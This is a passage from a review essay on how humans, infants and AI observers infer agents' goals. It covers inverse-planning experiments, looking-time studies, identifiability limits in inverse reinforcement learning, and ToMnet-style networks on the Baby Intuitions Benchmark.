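In 2017, Baker and colleagues tested inferences about beliefs as well as desires, this time comparing inverse planning with a model that used motion cues without planning. In one scenario, a hungry student leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

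In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, participants couldn't see the food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from the agent's path. Participants knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed but C was always open.

On one path, the agent sees the cart in the north, goes on until the west spot comes into view, and then returns to the north. The northern cart can't be A, because the agent would have stayed if A was open and would not have come back if it was closed. It can't be C either, because the agent would then have checked the east, where a better cart might have been open. So it must be B. The west must hold A, closed, because if C were there, the agent would have checked whether A was open in the east. People overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and the planning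 model gave the same result.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Planning, but the agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Planning, but walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model predicted people's ratings from whether the agent moved toward a given truck or toward another one. Even with 10 weights fitted to those ratings in the first experiment and 48 in the second, it did much worse than the full model on desires and hidden carts. It did as well as the full model on beliefs, although most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within them.

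The 0.91 correlation for desires is based on fewer distinct cases than it seems, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions had no detectable relation to those ratings. Its predictions for beliefs were still related to people's ratings after the same control, with a partial correlation of 0.28. The model also predicted that beliefs would vary more than desires within each type.

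### What infants expect

If infants already expect agents to act efficiently, that expectation is less likely to come from years of watching people. Infants can't rate goals, so researchers measure how long infants look at events. They repeat an event until the infant loses interest, then show new events and treat longer looking as a sign that the infant did not expect what happened.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) introduced an influential version of this test. Infants watch an agent jump over an obstacle to reach a goal. The researchers then remove the obstacle, and the agent either jumps as before or goes straight to the goal. An infant who remembered only the movement should find the straight path more surprising, because it is new. Infants' looking suggests they expect the straight path. A comparison group sees the same jumps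 with the obstacle out of the way, so the jumps are pointless from the beginning.

*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) summarizes similar evidence from nine-month-olds watching an abstract animated shape. Csibra and colleagues published the full study in 1999 and concluded that infants can attribute a goal without the usual visual signs of an agent. The 1998 paper proposes that infants explain actions by their outcomes before they explain them by states of mind. For example, they would first understand a chicken as crossing the road "to get to the other side", and only later as crossing because it wanted to be there. An infant at the earlier stage could invert a simple model of planning without representing beliefs or desires.

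Some evidence that infants attribute goals does not show that they reason about planning. In a 1998 experiment by Woodward, which *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes, infants of six and nine months watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. They looked longer when the hand later took the other toy. They may have attributed a goal, but a learned link between the hand and the first toy would have the same effect. Duh and Wang later found that 14-month-olds could attribute a goal to a person who acted inconsistently only if the person's first three actions were on the same object. An observer like M1, which in effect counts the actions toward each object, would reach the same conclusion whatever the order of the actions.

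Experience also matters. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* reports that infants start looking ahead to the target of a reaching hand at about seven months, and to the target of a mechanical claw a few months later. They also do better with actions they can perform themselves. These findings fit both a cue account in which infants learn from frequent examples and the idea that observers use their own ability to plan.

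Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, point out that even the jumping studies have simpler explanations. Infants might have a rule that agents go straight when nothing blocks them. Or they might learn during the experiment that this particular agent is efficient, or that it jumps just high enough to clear each barrier.

To test these explanations, Liu and Spelke kept a barrier in place but lowered it. Twenty infants aged six months first saw a ball jump over barriers 3 to 6 units high. The ball then cleared a 1-unit barrier with either a low jump or one as high as before. Neither path was straight, so a rule about straight paths could not distinguish them. Infants looked at the high jump for an average of 16.2 seconds and the low jump for 11.4 seconds, although the high jump was more familiar.

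Higher jumps were also faster, which might have made them more interesting to infants. Liu and Spelke checked for this in a second experiment by placing the barriers beyond the goal, so that neither jump was necessary. In the third, they used a ball that had previously jumped for no reason, to see whether infants needed evidence of its efficiency. They concluded from the data on all 60 infants that a general expectation that agents will use little effort explains the results better than habits of movement or the agent's past efficiency.

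Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants could infer how much an agent wants something from the effort it makes to get it. An agent reached two goals equally often but had to work harder to reach one of them. MIT's *How badly do you want something* describes a display in which a bouncing red ball leaps over an obstacle to get to a blue cartoon character. The infants expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach, which they could not have inferred by counting its visits to each goal. The result held when the researchers varied the height, width or slope of the path, so an explanation based on cues would need either several separate cues or one as abstract as effort.

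Later studies support the basic finding but also show its limits. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked at a difficult route for 10.3 seconds on average and an easy route to the same goal for 8.1. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports that infants expected an agent to keep pursuing an object even after new ones appeared, provided that the agent's earlier action had been efficient. But *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* did not find that 12-month-olds expected a helper to choose the help that saved the other agent more effort. In one of the online experiments in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants preferred to look at a rabbit that searched where it believed a toy was, whether that belief was true (58% of looking) or false (57%).

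Looking times can show that infants distinguish two events and that the difference depends on the obstacle, but not how infants arrive at their expectations. An infant might compare the effort that several routes would take, or might have learned that unnecessary movement is unusual. Most of these effects are also only a few seconds or percentage points, in samples of about 20 infants.

### The case for cues

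Cues are most convincing for explaining how people notice agents. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that within days of birth, infants turn toward simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. Newborns have had little time to learn how agents plan. Adults may also use cues to recognize some kinds of behavior, such as chasing, where one shape keeps turning toward another as the other moves. In principle, cues like these could alert an observer that something is worth interpreting as an agent, and the observer would then infer its goals by inverting planning.

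Malik and Isik (2023) argue in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* that cues can do more than this. In an online experiment, 308 people rated the relationship between two agents as friendly, neutral or adversarial, using 500 animations of the agents moving around a room with walls and two objects. Malik and Isik trained a network called SocialGNN to predict the most common rating for each animation. The network represents the agents and objects in each frame as points with properties such as position and speed, and links any two that are touching. It combines this information over time without inferring goals or simulating alternative actions.

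The study tested SocialGNN against SIMPLE, an inverse planner that proposes goals and relationships, simulates the movements they would produce, and compares those movements with the video. SocialGNN matched people's ratings better on new videos similar to its training set. On 100 videos with unfamiliar layouts and goals, SIMPLE matched the ratings better, but it needed thousands of times as much computing power.

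SocialGNN had one large advantage over SIMPLE because it learned from human ratings and SIMPLE did not. People often saw a relationship where the animation program had given the agents none. Of the 296 videos labeled neutral, people rated 80 as friendly and 120 as adversarial. An observer that recovered every true label would have agreed with the most common human rating in only 277 of the 500 videos, or 55%. SocialGNN could learn this tendency from its training data, but an inverse planner loses points when it infers the true label and people do not.

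The result is still a problem for the view that people use only inverse planning. SocialGNN and SIMPLE each explained differences in human ratings that the other did not. A similar network without the links between agents and objects did worse than SocialGNN, so the useful cues go beyond each agent's own motion. But the task was to classify a relationship, which may be easier to see directly than a particular goal. SocialGNN also did better than other visual networks on videos of real people, though far worse than humans. SIMPLE could not be tested on these videos because it needs a physical simulation of the scene.

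Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, looked for both processes in the brain. They scanned 25 people watching 50 of the animations. They expected SocialGNN to match activity in a region associated with social perception, and SIMPLE to match activity in a region associated with thinking about mental states. Instead, in both regions, each model explained some of the activity that the other did not.

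SocialGNN's match with brain activity peaked in the early to middle part of the 10-second videos, while SIMPLE's increased toward the end. This suggests that people start with a quick visual impression and reason about goals as more evidence comes in. However, the timing analysis was exploratory, and the difference was statistically significant only in the region for social perception. Brain scans of this kind are also too slow to show whether each region does both kinds of processing or the two regions exchange results.

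### A preference for predictable plans

People also depart from full inverse planning when there are too many plans to consider. Suppose an agent is collecting parts for a key. It could now finish an orange key in three steps or a green one in eight, but it earlier passed up another set of parts that would have made the orange key with less walking overall. A full inverse planner treats this as evidence against the orange key. An observer who never noticed the other set will choose orange, because that key now takes fewer steps to finish.

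Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, gave 47 adults nine problems in which they saw part of an agent's path and rated four products it might be trying to make. Full inverse planning had a correlation of 0.765 with their average ratings. The correlation was 0.916 for a model that favored plans an onlooker could easily predict from the path so far. Full inverse planning tended to fit worse when the agent had more parts left to collect, presumably because there were more ways to finish.

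The researchers designed the problems to make the two models disagree, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in everyday life. Some participants also matched the full planner better than the biased model. The limitation here is that the observer fails to consider all the agent's options, whereas in the gem puzzle of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the agent plans only a little way ahead. The biased model still compares the lengths of possible routes, so its success is evidence for limited planning rather than simple motion cues.

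### Inferring a relationship from a burrito

Most of these experiments use small grids, where the researcher sets the agent's possible actions and the penalty for each. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used short stories about everyday situations instead. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read about two characters who, for example, bit into the same burrito, fetched a knife to divide it, or went without. They judged how much the characters wanted the food, how close their relationship was, or how much effort the safer option would have taken.

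The model treats a relationship as something that changes the cost of an action, much as a wall does:

$$\text{cost} = \text{effort} + \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^{k}$$

*I* runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for an intimate one, risk measures how much the action exposes people to each other, and *k* controls how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. Suppose *k* is 1 and sharing bites has a risk of 4 and takes no effort. The discomfort is then 3.6 for near-strangers with *I* = 0.1, but only 0.4 for a couple with *I* = 0.9. If fetching a knife removes the risk and takes an effort of 1 on the same scale, the near-strangers should fetch it and the couple should bite. Biting is therefore good evidence of closeness. If the knife is so far away that fetching it takes an effort of 5, either pair should bite if they want the burrito enough, so biting is much weaker evidence of closeness.

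People's judgments followed this pattern. Participants took sharing bites as weaker evidence of intimacy when the characters were very hungry or the knife was hard to get. They took sharing as stronger evidence that the characters wanted the food when they knew that the relationship was formal. The model's predictions correlated with average judgments at about 0.99 in each pair of experiments. With weights estimated only from the food stories, the model also predicted judgments about acts such as sharing a bed or revealing a salary (correlation 0.98).

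Chen and colleagues compared the planning model with one that infers intimacy directly from how risky an action is. The simpler model correctly predicted that riskier sharing suggests a closer relationship, but it could not predict how hunger or effort weakens that inference because it had no information about either. A trained network that received all the same information as the planning model would be a stronger comparison. A language model generated the alternative actions for the planning model and scored the risk and effort of each option. Chen and colleagues suggest that planning is a more plausible account of human reasoning if it has to compare only a few relevant actions, though they do not claim that people come up with alternatives the way their system does.

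### Telling the accounts apart

A high correlation between a model's predictions and human judgments doesn't by itself show whether people invert planning or read cues. Baker and colleagues say in their 2017 paper that their theory describes which conclusions people draw from the evidence, not how they reach them. Someone might calculate the effort each route takes on the spot, or have learned from many examples to give much the same answers. A fair comparison would give a cue-based network and a planner equal access to human judgments, then test both on situations unlike those in training.

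The most useful situations would change how much effort an action takes without changing how it looks. For example, an agent might walk around a patch of red floor. If crossing red floor takes the same effort as any other step, the detour suggests a subgoal. If each red square takes as much effort as ten ordinary steps, the detour may just be the easiest route. Observers who use planning should change their interpretation as soon as they learn the new rule, while those who rely on learned cues should need examples of how agents behave around red floors.

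Time pressure could also help distinguish the two accounts. If reading cues is fast and planning is slow, people in a hurry should still notice where an agent is heading but pay less attention to the shortcuts it didn't take. Baker and colleagues also suggest testing whether the way people plan their own routes predicts how they interpret someone else's. If people who overlook a shortcut in their own planning also fail to see that an agent's ignoring it is evidence against the goal it leads to, they are probably using their own planning to infer what the agent wants.

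## Can behavior fix the goal without assumptions about the planner?

Every inverse planner described so far starts with a model of how the agent plans. Baker and colleagues, for example, assume a softmax agent, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume one that looks only a little way ahead. Without such an assumption, the goal and the planning are not identifiable from behavior, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one explanation, although assuming nothing would be safer if it worked. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the goal.

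### Many rewards for the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. Even an observer that knows how the agent plans usually can't recover those rewards completely. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every policy equally good.

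A softmax agent reveals more about its goal than a perfect one, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If all its rewards were zero, it would act at random. But several goals can still fit its behavior. In the corridor with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right, an agent that wants A steps left with probability 0.881 at β = 1. A second agent doesn't care where it ends up but dislikes stepping right, which has a reward of −2, while stepping left has a reward of 0. It steps left with the same probability, because its two options also differ by 2. An observer could never tell the two agents apart by watching them walk down this corridor, although they would go different ways if the goals swapped ends.

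Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits a softmax agent. Suppose that the agent follows policy π and that a reward one step later counts only δ times as much as a reward now, with δ below 1. Then for any function *V* that assigns a number to each state, the agent will follow π if its reward is

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

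*V* is the value the agent places on being in each state, and the behavior does not constrain it. In a corridor with ten squares and two actions, the observer must find 20 rewards, but the policy provides only ten independent probabilities, so ten numbers remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimation method would not remove it.

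If *V* is zero everywhere and β is 1, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, so in each state the actions the agent is more likely to take have higher reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) singles out this solution as particularly simple.

Choosing the wrong reward from this set does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies the changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of all policies in an environment, and adding *V* terms like these is one of them. Every reward in the set therefore ranks policies the same way the true reward does. The rankings can differ once the environment changes, as they do when the goals in the corridor swap ends.

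### Any goal fits with the right planner

The problem is much worse if the observer doesn't know how the agent plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. An observer that assumes good planning would have to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. An observer that thinks the student overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that the student loves writing through the night.

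Economists face the same difficulty with impatience. Someone who keeps putting off exercise may dislike it, or may value its benefits but give too much weight to today's effort. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that, without further restrictions, an observer can assume any degree of impatience and still find utilities that fit a person's choices exactly.

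In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize this to all planners. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it includes the agent's biases as well as its skill. A planner *p* and a reward *R* are compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every state, so the problem does not come from a lack of data.

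They prove that behavior then rules out no reward. Any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. That pair is compatible with π, so the reward could be the agent's.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has them. These goals are opposites in this hand, but either one explains the call.

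Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For Alice's choice they look like this:

| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always calls | 0 | 0 | Call |
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Call |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Call |

The second pair treats Alice as a perfect maximizer whose only reward is for doing exactly what she did. The third treats her as a perfect minimizer of the negative of that reward.

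Suppose an observer allows for four planners: one that picks the action Alice prefers, one that picks the other action, one that always calls and one that always folds. Alice may prefer either action, which makes eight combinations. Four of them lead to a call, and she prefers calling in two of those. If all eight are equally likely at first, the observer learns nothing about her preference from the call. If the observer instead gives the planner that picks the preferred action a prior of 0.90, its opposite 0.02, and the other two 0.04 each, the same call raises the probability that she prefers calling from 0.5 to 0.94, but only because the observer already assumed that she probably picks the action she prefers.

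### Why simplicity does not exclude the strange pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores rewards or always picks the worst action, even though such planners seem too bizarre to take seriously. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

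Given any compatible pair, a few instructions are enough to compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more turn that policy into a planner that returns it regardless of the reward. Therefore, for every compatible pair (*p*, *R*),

$$K(\text{planner that ignores rewards},\ \text{zero reward}) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

where *c* is the length of the extra instructions. This holds even for the simplest compatible pair, so the strange pair is at most slightly more complex than the best explanation of the behavior. The same argument covers the other two pairs in the table.

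A planner that ignores rewards can contain the agent's real planner and real goal and run them whatever reward it receives, so it doesn't need a long list of what to do in each situation. Reversing an explanation, so that a maximizer of *R* becomes a minimizer of −*R*, adds even less length, because a program that searches for the lowest number is about as short as one that searches for the highest.

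Other versions of the simplicity prior have similar problems. Penalizing slow programs doesn't help, because the strange pairs can run about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward favors the reward of zero, and requiring a simple planner favors the one that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses one pair in some states and another in the rest.

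These arguments show only that the strange pairs are nearly as simple as the best explanation. Under Solomonoff's prior, with *c* at 20 bits, an observer could still favor the true explanation over a strange one by up to a million to one if the true explanation is the simplest. That might be the case for a chess program, whose planner and goal are both short.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is not so for people. A realistic account of human biases has to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one account of a person's biases therefore requires information that is not in the person's behavior. They support this part of the argument with examples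 but do not prove it, and the reversed explanation does not depend on it.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

Moving A can show whether an agent wants A or dislikes stepping right. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough for a softmax agent. If the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in the two, at most one reward fits its behavior in both, apart from an added constant that never affects behavior. Observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount rates can also work. If the environments are too similar, however, a small error in estimating the policies can cause a large error in the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test of whether a set of environments is varied enough.

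An observer does better if it can choose the agent's environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an algorithm that finds a reward on *d* states to within an error of ε, using a number of environments proportional to log(*d*/ε). When ε is 0.01, going from a thousand states to a million increases that number by only about 60%. Amin and others continued this work in 2017 with repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer sees the agent perform a series of different tasks. Cao and colleagues note that these methods recover the reward only up to its scale, because an agent that never makes mistakes doesn't show how much its choices matter to it.

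All of these results assume that the observer knows the planner, meaning how the agent turns goals into actions. If it doesn't, changing the environment won't rule out an explanation that reverses both the goal and the planner. Suppose that Bob shows Alice his cards, she sees that her hand is better, and she calls. She would do this whether she wants money and picks what she prefers, or wants to lose and picks the opposite of what she prefers.

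Behavior in several environments can still reveal that a particular planning model is wrong, which behavior in a single environment often can't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the softmax model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability, so a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the agent plans this way. If no single reward fits the agent's behavior in two environments, either the planning model is wrong or the agent's rewards have changed.

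*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer that can also interfere. A user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and may misperceive the results. If the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, options that succeed 80% and 50% of the time will seem to succeed 90% and 75% of the time. The user will then behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates, so no amount of data on the user's choices can distinguish the two.

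By interfering, the observer can detect confirmation bias, where a user discounts the failures of an option they already believe in. The observer makes that option fail many times in a row, and a biased user keeps choosing it while an unbiased user gives it up. The test doesn't work for a user who misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, because that user sees the forced failures as an unbiased user would. The observer also needs to know in advance how each type of user learns and chooses, so this method, too, relies on assumptions about the planner.

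### Learning the planner as well as the goal

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn an agent's biases using only weak assumptions. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. The reversed explanation still fits under that assumption, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks.

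The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators in grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some saw only nearby rewards, others gave in to temptations along the way, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the demonstrators chose their actions noisily. A neural network that can represent many different planners had to infer the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum true reward an agent would earn by planning optimally for the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each observer predicted the demonstrators' moves after the walls had changed.

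| What the observer did | True reward earned, average of all 12 demonstrators | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed a softmax planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

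The observer in the last row made the best predictions but inferred almost worthless rewards, much as one would expect from the theorem. It scored 2.6% for each of the 12 demonstrators, so the rewards it inferred probably had nothing to do with what the demonstrators wanted. Starting from a near-optimal planner prevented this, even though training could then change the planner.

Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network planned only approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 88.5% for the network that started near-optimal. The exact planner also scored between 87.5% and 98.9% with the five biased demonstrators that chose without noise, although it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest a reason that would apply here too: an agent that eventually reaches the best square has shown where that square is, however badly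 it planned the route. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner's score fell as low as 8.7%, so in these grids ignoring noise could do far more damage than ignoring a bias. The researchers have not shown that the same is true of real people.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behavior alone is not enough and proposes training a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, using tasks whose rewards are known. This avoids writing down a planner, but it requires knowing what the agent wanted in the training tasks, and the agent has to pursue its goals in much the same way in new tasks.

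A bias can even help an observer infer an agent's preferences, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its preferences, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the reward it values more, so its choice reveals which reward it prefers.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

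No simple model of human planning will be exactly right, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite.

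If a planner's policy changes smoothly with its rewards, as a softmax planner's does, nearly opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. For example, the agent in the corridor might be almost indifferent, with the better step worth only 0.01 more to it than the worse one. At β = 1, it then steps left with probability 0.5025 if it wants A and 0.4975 if it wants B. A slight error in the model of planning could easily reverse the observer's conclusion. Even with a perfect model, the observer would need about 160,000 steps to identify the goal correctly 98% of the time. However, measuring only whether the inferred goal is correct ignores how strongly the agent cares, so a mistake about an almost indifferent agent counts as much as one about a determined agent.

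Skalse and Abate also prove that the error can reach at least 0.5 if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate δ. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.99 gets 990 for entering a square and loses 1,000 one step later, when it leaves. The discounted loss counts as 990, so the two cancel and the agent has no reason to visit the square. An observer that assumes δ = 0.98 counts the loss as 980 and calculates that a visit is worth 10. If the agent's other rewards are around 1, this mistake outweighs all of them. The same can happen if the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead. By contrast, the wrong rationality parameter only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

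These worst-case results show that some rewards lead to large errors, not that most do. The example needs large rewards that almost exactly cancel out, so an observer whose goal prior excluded such rewards would avoid this particular mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, provided the true one remains among them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong planning models caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

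*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging guarantee for people who are slightly mistaken about their task. The reward an observer learns from them works about as well in new environments as their own behavior does. The guarantee requires that a single reward, close to the true one, explains the person's behavior in every environment. A wrong discount rate does not necessarily satisfy this condition, so the guarantee does not contradict Skalse and Abate's results.

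### What predicting and helping require

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where inferring preferences is worthwhile despite these problems. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been high and has changed little, so past data can't directly show what people would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and others assumed that drivers choose rationally, estimated their preferences, and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gas could make most Danes better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions.

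A forecast of behavior doesn't need a unique goal if every explanation that fits the data gives the same forecast. Rolland and colleagues identify conditions under which an observer can train an optimal agent for a new environment without determining the reward uniquely. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible given the observed behavior when the observer is also uncertain about the agent's beliefs about the world.

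A maximizer of *R* and a minimizer of −*R* would behave the same way in any new environment. An observer can therefore predict the agent without knowing which it is, but an assistant needs to know in order to help. If Alice maximizes *R* and an assistant mistakes her for a minimizer of −*R*, it will try to bring about whatever she likes least.

Since the two explanations make the same predictions, no behavior can change the odds between them. If an observer starts out believing that people are 99 times as likely to pursue what they value as to systematically avoid it, the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a lifetime of watching them. To learn what an agent values, an observer therefore needs either a prior that agents tend to choose what is better for them or independent knowledge of what the agent wants in some cases. The prior can be quite weak, since it allows for noise, false beliefs and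 many kinds of bias. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", and infer that people must share some of them because they often agree about what others want.

Without that prior, an observer can still learn that an agent's route depends on where A is, not on left versus right. If it assumes that the agent will keep planning the same way, it can also predict that the agent will go to the other end of the corridor if A is moved there. But it cannot tell whether the agent wants A or wants to avoid A and always fails.

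## What training data and capacity make a learned observer attribute goals?

A learned observer such as ToMnet gets its assumptions about agents from its training data and architecture. To test whether it has learned that agents pursue goals or has only stored surface patterns, researchers borrow a method from the infant studies. They show the observer some behavior, change the situation, and check which of two endings it predicts less well.

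### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts several infant experiments into short videos of simple shapes moving around a grid. Each episode has eight videos that introduce an agent, followed by a test video with two possible endings. In the preference task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects in all eight videos, and each object stays in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places for the test. In the expected ending, the agent goes to the same object in its new place, while in the unexpected ending it goes to the old place, where the other object now is. The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier videos, so an observer that has stored only the movement will find it less surprising.

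A network's surprise is its largest prediction error at any step. The network gets an episode right if this error is larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing scores 50%. The other tasks test whether an observer ties a preference to a particular agent, accepts that an agent will choose another object when its favorite is walled in, expects efficient routes, and treats a key as necessary only when a barrier is in the way.

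Networks first train on 28,000 episodes of four simpler kinds, all with expected endings. In one kind, two objects sit right beside the agent, and it keeps choosing the same one even when their positions change. In another, the agent walks to a single object farther away. An observer that combined what it learned from these two kinds should pass the preference task.

Gandhi's group tested three networks based on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next move, one by averaging over the frames of each earlier video and the other by processing them in order. The third predicted the next frame of the video. The table gives their scores in percent, and those of an inverse planner from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

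| What the observer should expect | Averaging network | Sequential network | Video network | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its preferred object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may have other preferences | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| The agent settles for an object it can reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agents take efficient routes | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
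| The agent fetches a key only if it needs one | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |

The 26.3% is more informative than the scores near 50%, because a network that was guessing would have scored higher. The averaging network had learned to predict a place instead of an object. In about 70% of trials, the other two predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of what it had chosen before.

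Some of the higher scores also come from simple rules. All three networks scored above 98% on the version of the key task with no barrier, but between 47% and 63% when the right answer depended on whether a barrier blocked the object. A network that always predicts a direct approach to the object would produce much the same pattern.

The training episodes did contain evidence that agents follow objects, and the networks' errors on the training tasks were low overall. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the difference in distance may explain why the two networks that process frames in order failed. The objects in the training task were so close that the videos were very short, and these networks may not have generalized to longer ones. A simpler possible explanation for the sequential network's failure is that it learned this training task far less well than the averaging network did, as *Commonsense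 psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports.

### How infants do on the same test

Stojnić's group showed six tasks from the benchmark to 11-month-olds over Zoom, with 47 to 49 infants per task in the main experiment. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in two tasks, the preference task and the one in which an efficient agent takes a needlessly long route. In the other four, the difference in looking time was not statistically significant.

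The researchers put infants' looking times and networks' prediction errors on a common scale and measured the difference between them. The three networks differed from the infants by 0.297 to 0.492, while a hypothetical observer that was never surprised differed by only 0.143. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because infants reacted little in most tasks. An observer without expectations was therefore bound to come close, and an observer that gave every intended answer might have matched the infants badly. The preference task is a better comparison because the infants passed it and the networks failed, although the infants' result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). A smaller experiment had found the same effect in infants.

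Infants may also have failed because of how the videos were designed. In the task with two agents, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, and infants may have looked at it longer because it was new. Earlier infant studies therefore support the benchmark's intended answers better than infants' performance on the benchmark does.

### What the successful planner assumes

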